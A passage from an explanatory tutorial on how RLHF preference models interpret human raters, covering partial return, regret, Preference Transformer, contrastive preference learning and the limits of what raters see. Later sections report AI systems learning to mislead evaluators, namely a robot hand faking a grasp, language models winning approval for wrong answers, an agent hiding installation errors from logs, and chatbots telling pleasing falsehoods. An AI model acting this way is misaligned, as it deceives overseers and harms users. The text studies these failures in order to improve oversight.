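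Knox and colleagues found a more serious gap in their own data from human raters. In their first set of pairs, both segments in a pair always contained the same number of moves before any ending, which left the reward's constant undetermined and made the partial-return model fail. This happened even though they had planned the pairs carefully, using the true reward to spread them over a range of differences in partial return and in the value of the start and end states, and including many pairs for which partial return and regret predict different choices.

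The researchers returned to the raters with two new kinds of pair:

- One segment reached an ending, such as the destination or a sheep, and the other did not.
- Both segments reached the same ending, but one got there one or two moves sooner and spent the remaining time in the absorbing state.

This second stage added only a few hundred answers to the roughly 1,400 from the first. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used the same two-stage procedure for its own delivery task and describes the added segments as essential for the partial-return model.

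Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement could not have found the missing comparisons among the first-stage pairs. Reward models that differ only by a constant predict the same preferences for all of those pairs, so the variance is zero. Their predictions would differ for a pair in which one robot reaches the door earlier, but a selection rule can choose such a pair only if someone has included early arrivals among the candidates.

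## What raters respond to within a clip

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that people prefer the clip that earns more reward. Knox and colleagues give an example where this is probably wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash swerves and escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, while the first car has not lost any yet. The first clip therefore has the higher partial return, but most people would prefer the second because they can see that the first car is about to crash.

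To fit that answer, the reward model could learn that speeding towards a wall is bad, which would be useful, but it could instead learn that scraping a wall is good.

### Partial return and regret

While partial return adds up the rewards within a clip, *regret* is how much total reward the clip's moves lost compared with acting optimally. To calculate it, write $V^*(s)$ for the total reward that the best policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. If moves have predictable results, a move that earns $r_t$ and leads from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ has a regret of

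$$V^*(s_t)-\big(r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})\big)$$

This is zero if the move was the best one available. Adding up the moves of a clip of $L$ steps gives

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t+V^*(s_L)\Big)$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Regret is therefore the start value minus the sum of the partial return and the end value.

Suppose the delivery robot is six moves from the door and each move has a reward of −1. The robot makes two moves towards the door in clip A and two moves away from it in clip B.

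| Clip | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two moves towards the door | −6 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| B: two moves away from the door | −6 | −2 | −8 | 4 |

Each move in clip B costs 2, one for the move itself and one for the move needed to undo it. The regret model puts these numbers into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the sign reversed because lower regret is better:

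$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A))}}$$

It predicts that raters choose clip A 98% of the time. The partial-return model predicts 50%.

The same calculation explains the car example. If the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape, the first car starts at a value of 0, receives a reward of 0 during the clip and ends at a value of −100, so its regret is 100. The second car could not have done better than a scrape, so it starts at −5. It receives −5 during the clip and ends at 0, so its regret is 0.

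The two models make the same prediction whenever both clips change the state's value by the same amount, as when both start in the same state and run until no more reward can follow. So if moves have predictable results, comparing whole runs from the same start can't show which model describes raters better. Short clips leave out more of the outcome, so the models' predictions can differ more.

If the robot takes the best route and a gust of wind blows it into the flower bed, the formula above counts the damage as regret. Knox and colleagues therefore use the expected result of each action instead of the actual one, so the best action has no regret even if its result is unlucky. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, the regret of that action is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, which is the negative of the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$.

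### How well each model predicts people's answers

Knox and colleagues compared the models on the grid delivery task, using raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The raters first learned the rules by steering the van, with rewards described as dollars gained or lost. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded raters who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because everyone had learned the same reward function, the researchers could calculate the true partial return and regret of every clip.

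They measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to, using the cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Average loss per answer |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A model that gave every actual answer a probability of 54% would have a loss of 0.62, and one that gave them 57% would have a loss of 0.57. Regret is clearly the better predictor, but neither model predicts individual answers very well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since an answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 under either model.

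Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, raters tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return alone therefore can't explain their answers. But this doesn't show that people estimate regret as the formula defines it, because other models also score a clip partly by where it ends.

The regret model mainly reduced the number of answers needed to learn a near-optimal policy, meaning one that scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is optimal. The researchers split the data into smaller training sets and counted how often each model led to such a policy. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model succeeded more often, although the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest sets. With about 180 answers or more, both models always succeeded, and the regret model's policies almost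 always scored slightly higher.

Regret is harder to use because the learner has to know what the best policy would earn under a reward function that keeps changing during training. To avoid solving the task again after every change, Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance and recorded how much of each feature, such as road surface or coins, each policy would encounter. They could then quickly estimate what each policy would earn under any new reward weights and use the highest estimate to approximate the optimum. This works if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a reasonable assumption on a grid but often not for a robot with a camera.

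### What unlimited answers would reveal

A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons would be enough to recover the behaviour it makes optimal. Knox and colleagues proved that every reward is identifiable if raters choose the lower-regret clip more than half the time. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the clips that win most often show which actions are best in each state. Any reward function that reproduces all the raters' choices must make those same actions optimal.

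Partial return offers no such guarantee. Besides the additive constant and the detours that don't fit in a clip, Knox and colleagues found a problem with risky choices. Suppose the robot can take a safe route worth 0 or a risky one with an even chance of earning $w$ or losing 10. The risky route is better on average only if $w$ is more than 10. A rater who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes prefers a win to the safe route and the safe route to a loss whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so no number of these answers can show which route the robot should take.

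A rater who judges by regret prefers the risky route when $w$ is 11, even if they see it lose, and the safe route when $w$ is 9, even if they see the risky one win, because they judge the choice of route rather than how it turned out. Preferences between gambles like these show how much better one outcome is than another, whereas preferences between outcomes show only their order. Raters who judge by partial return could reveal the size of the difference only through their mistakes, as in the flower-bed example.

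Single-move clips create another problem for partial return. A discount factor affects only later rewards, so the partial return of one move is the same however much the rater cares about the future. Regret takes later rewards into account even in a one-move clip, so answers based on regret depend on the discount factor.

These proofs show how informative each kind of answer would be, not which kind people give. Regret-based answers are more informative because the rater has already worked out what the agent should do. If raters are wrong about that, the reward model learns their mistake. Suppose the raters don't know about a quick passage behind a bench. A robot heading for it would appear to be going the wrong way, and more answers would only make the reward model more confident that this is bad.

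Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their regret model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour. They designed the delivery task so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was hard to find from most squares. The regret model still predicted the raters' answers better, so it can evidently tolerate some mistakes. However, the raters had just practised the task, and someone judging an unfamiliar machine might do much worse.

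### Forecasting what the agent will do

Assmus and colleagues make a weaker assumption in SP3O. Their raters only need to forecast how well the policy on the screen will continue to perform, which they may be able to judge from watching it, and don't need to know the best policy. If a robot always approaches the door and then stops one square short, a rater who has noticed this would expect little from another approach. Under the regret model, the rater would find no fault with the same approach until the robot stops.

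SP3O's model also leaves out the value of the starting state, which matters if clips start in different places. Suppose that in clip C the robot starts one square from the door and walks two squares away. It loses 2 during the clip and would lose another 3 by going straight back to the door, for a total of −5. Clip A, in which the robot starts six squares away and walks towards the door, has a total of −6. Without discounting, SP3O's model predicts that raters prefer clip C 73% of the time. The regret model predicts that they prefer clip A 98% of the time, because the robot in clip C started in a good position and made two bad moves.

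I expect most people to agree with the regret model here, at least if they are asked how well the robot behaved. The 2017 instruction to ignore how an agent had got into its situation also supports this. But the available evidence doesn't settle the question, because Assmus and colleagues used a simulated rater that followed their own model, and the correlation that Knox and colleagues measured combined start and end values in a single number.

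### Memorable moments and the order of events

Partial return and regret both add up a score for each move, and each score depends only on the current state and action. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped both assumptions. They argue that earlier events in a video can affect how people judge later ones, and they cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the claim that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. Their model scores a clip by

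$$\hat R(A)=\sum_{t\in A} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns both from the comparisons. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this becomes the usual formula.

Kim and colleagues compared this with a reward model that has no memory and with a 2022 method by Early and colleagues, whose reward model uses an LSTM, an older type of network with memory. All three learned from the same human answers and then trained policies on fixed recordings. These are average scores over four datasets of each kind:

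| Task | True reward | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer came close to the true reward on walking and hopping, and had by far its largest advantage in the maze. This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that raters respond to history, because the methods also differ in their type of network. The LSTM did worse than the memoryless model on the robot arm despite having a memory. At least one of the walking datasets came from a single rater who followed rules planned in advance, so it is weak evidence of how people normally watch a clip.

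Kim and colleagues train the policy on the rewards $\hat r_t$ alone, without the weights. If the model assigns a high weight, rather than a very low reward, to the moment a parcel is dropped, the policy may not learn how much the drop mattered to the rater.

Raters might also give too much weight to whatever they saw last, which is different from caring about where a clip ends because of what will happen next. A designer could tell these apart by showing raters two clips with the same start, end and total reward but a different order of events. For instance, the robot could trample a flower on its first move in one clip and on its last move in the other. Both clips then have the same partial return and the same regret, so a consistent preference for one would show that order matters. Kim and colleagues support their argument partly with an eye-tracking study in which video-game players took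 longer and moved their eyes more at important moments, but raters watching a clip may behave differently from people playing a game.

### When the learner mistakes advantage for reward

Most systems assume that raters' answers reflect partial return, but raters may respond to regret instead. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that if the answers come from regret, the step scores that best predict them are the optimal advantages. In the delivery example, a move towards the door gets 0 and a move away gets −2, although the true reward for both is −1.

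This mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so a policy can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by always taking the best action. The scores can also speed up training because each one shows immediately whether a move was good. In simulations on 100 grids, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from these scores than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the partial-return model has worked well in practice despite describing people poorly.

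Real data give only approximate advantages and still leave the additive constant undetermined. The researchers found that this causes problems with loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. Stepping away from the door and back totals −2 with the correct scores. If each learned score is 1.5 too high, the total is +1, and the robot can collect reward forever by repeating the loop instead of delivering the parcel. If every loop has a negative total, the robot ends the episode even in tasks where it should keep going.

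A test of this in 1,080 simulated runs compared two ways of using the learned scores: treating them as rewards and planning ahead, or taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding segments that continue after an episode ends moved the best action's score closer to zero but did not fully remove the problem.

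Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action is highest. It also requires no further reinforcement learning. But it works only if raters respond to regret. If they respond to partial return, the robot would choose whichever action has the highest immediate reward and ignore later consequences.

Advantages also depend on the layout. If someone moves the door, a reward model that has learned "each move loses 1 point and trampling flowers loses 10" is still correct, but one that has learned "moving east is good" is not. A designer who wants to reuse a reward model in another layout should check what it has learned, even if the first robot performs perfectly.

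The distinction between reward and advantage also matters for chatbots, which developers commonly train to maximise the score of each response without considering later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a response can affect the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the later consequences. The calculation is the same either way, but interpreting the score as an advantage relies on raters having thought about those consequences.

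### Learning a policy directly from regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use regret-based answers without a reward model. Their method relies on a result for agents that receive a bonus for keeping their actions varied. For such an agent, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Better actions get higher probabilities, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the advantages in the regret model:

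$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(A)-S(B))}},\qquad S(A)=\sum_{t\in A}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose the robot's current policy would choose the two moves in clip A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and those in clip B with 0.2 and 0.1. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers clip A is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%. If the rater chooses clip B, training makes the moves in clip B more likely relative to those in clip A.

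The additive constant is no longer a problem, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues proved that the method recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited regret-based answers. With limited answers, many policies fit the data equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has rated. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the losing clip's score by a number between 0 and 1, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

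The method was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks with a program as the rater. When the robot observed exact positions and each segment appeared in only one comparison, the method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it did about as well as a method that learns a reward model first, and took 10.2 hours to train instead of 16.5. However, the program based its answers on regret, as the method assumes raters do.

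The results with human answers were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 answers per dataset from the walking and hopping tasks in the Preference Transformer experiments. They first trained a network to predict preferences between whole segments and used it to label many more pairs. Their method scored 109 on one hopping dataset, against 87 for Preference Transformer, but only 48 against 77 on one walking dataset. They suspect this was because the rater followed preplanned rules instead of judging by regret. If so, the method's success depends on how people answer, which a designer may not know in advance.

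The method also requires the rater's discount factor, which is hard to ask about. The method is still used, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) includes it in its technical background. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way to train language models without a separate reward model, is a special case of the method in which each segment is a single response and both responses answer the same prompt.

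### Telling raters what to judge

Designers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026. They taught participants the rewards in a grid delivery game, then tried to steer their answers towards either partial return or regret:

| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
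|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39 and 43, with 42 controls | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game and test it in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage answers based on partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage answers based on regret. Each group had nine or ten people, who each gave about 50 answers. The statistical tests compared individual answers, so a few unusual raters could have had a large influence on the results.

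In the experiment with two games, learning to calculate regret seems to have tired people, who reported more difficulty focusing than those who had learned partial return. Regret training also had less room to change people's answers, because the untrained control group already answered largely according to regret. The regret model described this group better than the partial-return model described people trained to use partial return. This supports the earlier finding that people naturally lean towards regret, although the evidence again comes from a simple grid game.

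Another experiment, with 10 people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. One group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make them consider where the van actually ended up, including any luck. Their answers did not move significantly towards a model based on that outcome, but moved significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck. A plausible wording can evidently have an effect its designer did not intend, so it needs testing on actual raters.

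Policies were usually better when raters' choices agreed more closely with a preference model, but not always. People trained to judge by partial return followed it closely, yet the reward functions learned from their answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Raters can therefore do what the designer asked and still leave out information needed to learn a good reward function.

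The researchers say that their methods change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. This is plausible in the experiments, where participants had learned fixed rewards. Asking them about immediate outcomes instead of good decisions changes the question but not those rewards. Raters can answer either question honestly, as long as the learner interprets each answer according to the question the rater was answering.

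In real tasks, it is harder to tell whether researchers are changing a rater's preference or only how the rater expresses it. When the 2017 team told raters to prefer an upright robot, they gave them a new criterion for good behaviour. Showing raters a calculated score could have a similar effect, since they may copy the number instead of judging the clip. Calculating the score also requires a known reward function, so the researchers present this method only as a proof of concept. They also cite studies in which people changed their answers after learning that those answers would train an AI system, which suggests that preferences are not completely stable even when nobody tries to change them.

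A designer can check how training affects raters by having them compare whole runs that start in the same state and reach a true ending. If moves have predictable results, partial return and regret rank these runs the same way, so training raters to use one or the other should not change their choices. If it does, the training has probably confused them or changed what they value.

Asking both kinds of question may also be useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting the answers in separate sets and telling the learner which is which. For the robot's risky route, one set would show that winning is better than losing, and the other whether the risk was worth taking.

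## What the rater is not shown

A rater can watch both clips carefully, understand the question and still choose the worse one if the display leaves out something important. Suppose an overhead camera shows the delivery robot putting its parcel down at the door. The video doesn't show that a glass inside it broke when the robot hit a kerb, or that rain will soak the parcel tonight because the robot left it outside the porch. A better sensor could reveal the broken glass now, but someone has to wait for the rain damage or predict it.

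### A hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced Christiano and colleagues' method, describes a simulated robot that had to grasp objects while human evaluators watched on video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

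If raters reward a hand that looks like it is grasping, training reinforces whatever produces that look, and hovering in the right place is probably easier than grasping. The agent could have learned this without any intention to deceive. Collecting more answers from the same camera angle would only have made the reward model more confident in its mistake.

Raters can also miss information that is in front of them because they don't have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or 10 minutes to judge a computer program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their wrong answers. The share they approved rose from 41% to 65% on the reading task, with a reward model built for that task, and by 18 percentage points on the programming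 task.

The programming result is partly due to the experiment's design. People in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. People judged the finished programs but didn't provide the training reward. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model is rewarded only for passing the kind of checks that hurried raters make.

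### A rater who has to guess

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Let $G(s)$ be the true total reward of a run $s$, and let $O(s)$ be what the rater sees of it. The rater considers every run $s'$ that might have produced this view, gives each a probability $B(s'\mid O(s))$, and judges the run by its expected reward:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

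The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$, the total reward the rater estimates from what is shown, in place of the true total. The standard method assumes that raters see everything, so if each state always produces the same view, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, from unlimited comparisons. The policy then learns to produce runs that look good to the rater.

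In the main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. Installing the driver earns a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts 1 more if an installation fails.

Suppose half of CUDA installations succeed. If the driver appears in the log but CUDA does not, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it stopped after the driver. A hidden failure is really worth −5, but the rater values it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. The rater correctly values a visible failure at −4, so a rater who compares the two will choose the hidden failure about 99% of the time.

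| Policy | True average reward | Average reward as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Install both and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install both and hide any errors | 3.0 | 5.7 |

The policy therefore learns to hide errors. Making the rater slightly more suspicious would not prevent this, because hiding errors looks best until the rater thinks there is at least a five in six chance that a log showing no errors conceals a failure.

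Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better than the truly best policy and makes raters overestimate its runs by more. They call the opposite problem *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true reward so that raters underestimate it less. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

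They proved that if the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking, then the best-looking policy must have at least one of these problems. Write $J$ for a policy's true average reward, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average reward as the rater sees it, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates its runs. Then

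$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$, so either $\bar E^+$ must be higher or $\bar E^-$ must be lower.

### Trusting and suspicious raters

In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install the numerical package NumPy. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same in the log as not trying to install it. The agent can turn on a detailed log, but the user dislikes reading it.

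Suppose a successful NumPy installation is worth 5 more than stopping after Python, or 4 more with the detailed log, and a failed one is worth 1 less. Half of installations succeed. The next table shows how each policy looks to a suspicious rater, who thinks a silent log means success 10% of the time, and to a trusting rater, who thinks it does 90% of the time.

| Policy | True average | Suspicious rater | Trusting rater |
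|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy, log only errors | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy, detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The suspicious rater teaches the agent to produce a log that nobody wants, and the trusting rater teaches it to skip installing NumPy. Neither teaches the best policy, which is to install NumPy with the default log. A level of trust in between wouldn't help, because the rater can't tell a silent success from doing nothing, and doing nothing never risks a visible error. The designer has to change what the log shows, for instance by adding one short line after a success.

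These examples probably make raters look more careful than they are. As Lang and colleagues acknowledge, real people don't calculate expected rewards over every possible run. Their experiments used simulated raters that followed the model exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but can't show how often human raters cause these failures.

### Correcting for what raters believed

A designer who knows what raters believe when they see each display can account for those beliefs when training the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters on four versions of their examples. The standard method failed on all four, while the corrected method found the best policy on three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck.

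Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to determine the right behaviour. If an agent installs CUDA successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's answers therefore determine only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function could fit every answer and still give a huge reward for suppressing messages.

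Listing a rater's beliefs about every possible run is also impractical. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about a smaller set of features instead. If a rater approved the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, the learner should attribute that approval to grasping rather than hovering. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments. A designer could try a simple version by asking raters what they think happened as well as which clip they prefer.

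In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a second AI model to read an agent's complete run and report deception that a judge shown only the final result would miss.

### Consequences that come later

Raters can partly make up for not seeing later consequences by predicting them from where a clip ends, but the agent's behaviour may influence those predictions. This is a particular risk with chatbots that give advice. A false promise may please a customer at the time and only later lead to a bad purchase. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), current training methods still rely heavily on people's immediate judgements of single responses.

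In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, each customer had three products to choose from and needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a TV. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or nothing.

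The researchers measured how well the customer did as follows:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 when another suitable TV cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

A simulated rater, the language model Llama-3.1-70B, provided 11,000 preference pairs for each of the three tasks. In one condition, it compared two chatbots straight after the conversations. In the other, it was first told how the customer's decision had turned out. In the main version of this second condition, called partial hindsight, it was told whether the chosen product met the requirement.

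With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual results got worse. When the rater saw outcomes first, both improved. These are the final averages for Llama-2-7B, one of the two chatbots tested, on the shopping task, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Customer's actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
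| After outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Satisfaction rose during training but ended much lower when judged with hindsight. A company that tracked only customer ratings would therefore have chosen the worse chatbot.

Liang and colleagues also tested the two kinds of trained chatbot on 200 people recruited online. In each of 10 shopping scenarios, 10 people saw one chatbot's answers and 10 saw the other's. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

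| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The initial ratings were almost the same, so they did not predict the difference in results. The human evaluation is good evidence that hindsight training produced a more useful chatbot in this task, but none of the training preferences came from people.

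In a separate check on 10 scenarios, the simulated rater always preferred the same chatbot as the majority of 30 people. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A simulated rater that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all 10 scenarios about 6% of the time.

### Why an imperfect simulation can help

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome doesn't have to be accurate to improve training, as long as the response being judged can't influence it. A simplified version of the argument compares two ways of scoring a response $y$. Let $P(d\mid y)$ be the probability that the user makes decision $d$ after reading it. Immediate and hindsight feedback then score the response as

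$$V_{\text{immediate}}(y)=\sum_d P(d\mid y)\,\hat u_y(d),\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(y)=\sum_d P(d\mid y)\,\tilde u(d)$$

Here $\hat u_y(d)$ is how good the rater, after reading the response, expects the decision to be, and $\tilde u(d)$ is how good it turns out to be in the simulation. A chatbot can raise the immediate score by making the rater too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight score only by changing what the user decides.

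Suppose a customer needs an 8K TV and none of the three products has 8K. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If it lies, the customer buys a TV expecting a score of 1 but actually gets −1. Immediate feedback favours the lie. Now suppose a simulator determines the outcome but gets a random one in five purchases wrong. The lie then scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average, which is still lower than the 0 for telling the truth. Lying would score higher only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time.

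The argument is weaker if the simulator makes systematic errors. For example, if it always reports that one brand of TV has 8K, training can teach a chatbot to earn high scores by steering customers to that brand, even though the chatbot can't cause the error. The designer should therefore compare simulated and real outcomes separately for each common decision, since a good average could hide a large error about one product.

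The same problem can affect simulated users. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that compares simulated users with the real conversations they are meant to reproduce, then uses the differences to improve the simulation. Such comparisons can find mistakes that look plausible to someone reading only the simulated conversation.

In RLHS, the rater considers the conversation as well as the outcome, so flattering language may still affect the score. The simulator may also repeat the chatbot's false claims as facts if it reads the conversation. The designer can reduce this risk by giving the simulator only the user's decision and independent information about the product.

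An accurate simulation can still leave out part of the outcome. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 and called it the only suitable option, although another cost $770. During training, the rater had learned whether the chosen product was suitable, but nothing about the alternatives.

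Some consequences also take months to appear. Liang and colleagues proved that if the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, whatever happens afterwards can change the difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible at each step. This shrinks quickly if later rewards count for much less. But if each step is a day, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and rewards vary by up to 1 point a day, the rater would have to see about 15 months to bring the limit below 1 point. A computer can simulate 15 months quickly, but any mistakes may build up over that time. The RLHS experiments avoided this difficulty, because their outcomes depended on a single purchase.

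### What the remedies cost

Improving the display is usually cheaper than predicting the future, so designers should first check whether the missing information already exists. These are the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Remedy | When it helps | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't tell" button | Raters know that something is unclear | Fewer usable answers | Failures that raters don't suspect |
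| Depth cues, another camera or a short log | The clip hides a relevant fact | Set-up and judging time | Anything the equipment doesn't record |
| Automatic outcome check | A program can measure success | Writing and testing the check | Anything outside the check |
| Longer rollouts | Consequences appear soon | Robot or computer time, and judging time | Later consequences |
| Simulated outcomes | Consequences appear late but are predictable | Building and testing the simulator | Systematic errors |
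| Delayed ratings | Only real experience will show the result | Waiting, reminders and privacy | People who never respond |

A "can't tell" button would have helped little in the robot hand case if raters felt sure they had seen a grasp. Also, if the system discards "can't tell" answers, an agent whose behaviour is always unclear gets no negative feedback. It is better to send unclear pairs to someone who can see the full record.

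Extra views take time to watch. If a second camera lengthens each judgement from 4 seconds to 6, an hour of work yields 600 answers instead of 900. The second camera is worth the time if the first hides a failure that the agent can exploit, since no number of extra answers based on the first view would correct the mistake. Long agent logs are harder to use because raters may not read them. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many judgements based on partial views with a few based on full information, which take more effort to collect.

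Better judges don't solve the problem if they see the same incomplete display. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports experiments with long-running AI agents that similarly suggest that, on some open-ended goals, the information a judge receives limits supervision more than the judge's quality does.

Showing more of a run can help, but the question also matters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, used an AI judge to score the actions of an agent learning household tasks in a text-based simulator. They varied how much of the run the judge saw and what they asked it. These are the agent's final success rates:

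| Question for the AI judge | Judge saw the run up to the action | Judge saw the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Did this action help achieve the goal? | 78.3% | 82.9% |
| Will the task succeed after this action? | 79.0% | 69.3% |

Agents trained only on whether they completed the task succeeded 72.8% of the time. The second question was less useful when the rater saw the whole run, because the answer was then the same for every action in it. Human raters might respond differently, but a designer who adds later footage should check that the question is still about the behaviour in the clip.

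Delayed ratings use real consequences, so they avoid a simulator's errors, but they are slow and incomplete. Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then rate it again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks, and only 71 of the 182 recorded conversations received a follow-up.

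Trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downwards, which participants attributed to checking other sources or reconsidering their options. With so few people, the result is only suggestive. The extension also has to track browsing and email to time its questions. Users choose whether to share their browsing history with the researchers, but some people will still refuse to install such a tool.

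### Finding the gaps

A designer can look for missing information before training begins, then repeat the search as the agent improves:

1. List every fact that determines whether the agent has done well, including facts that nobody will know until later.
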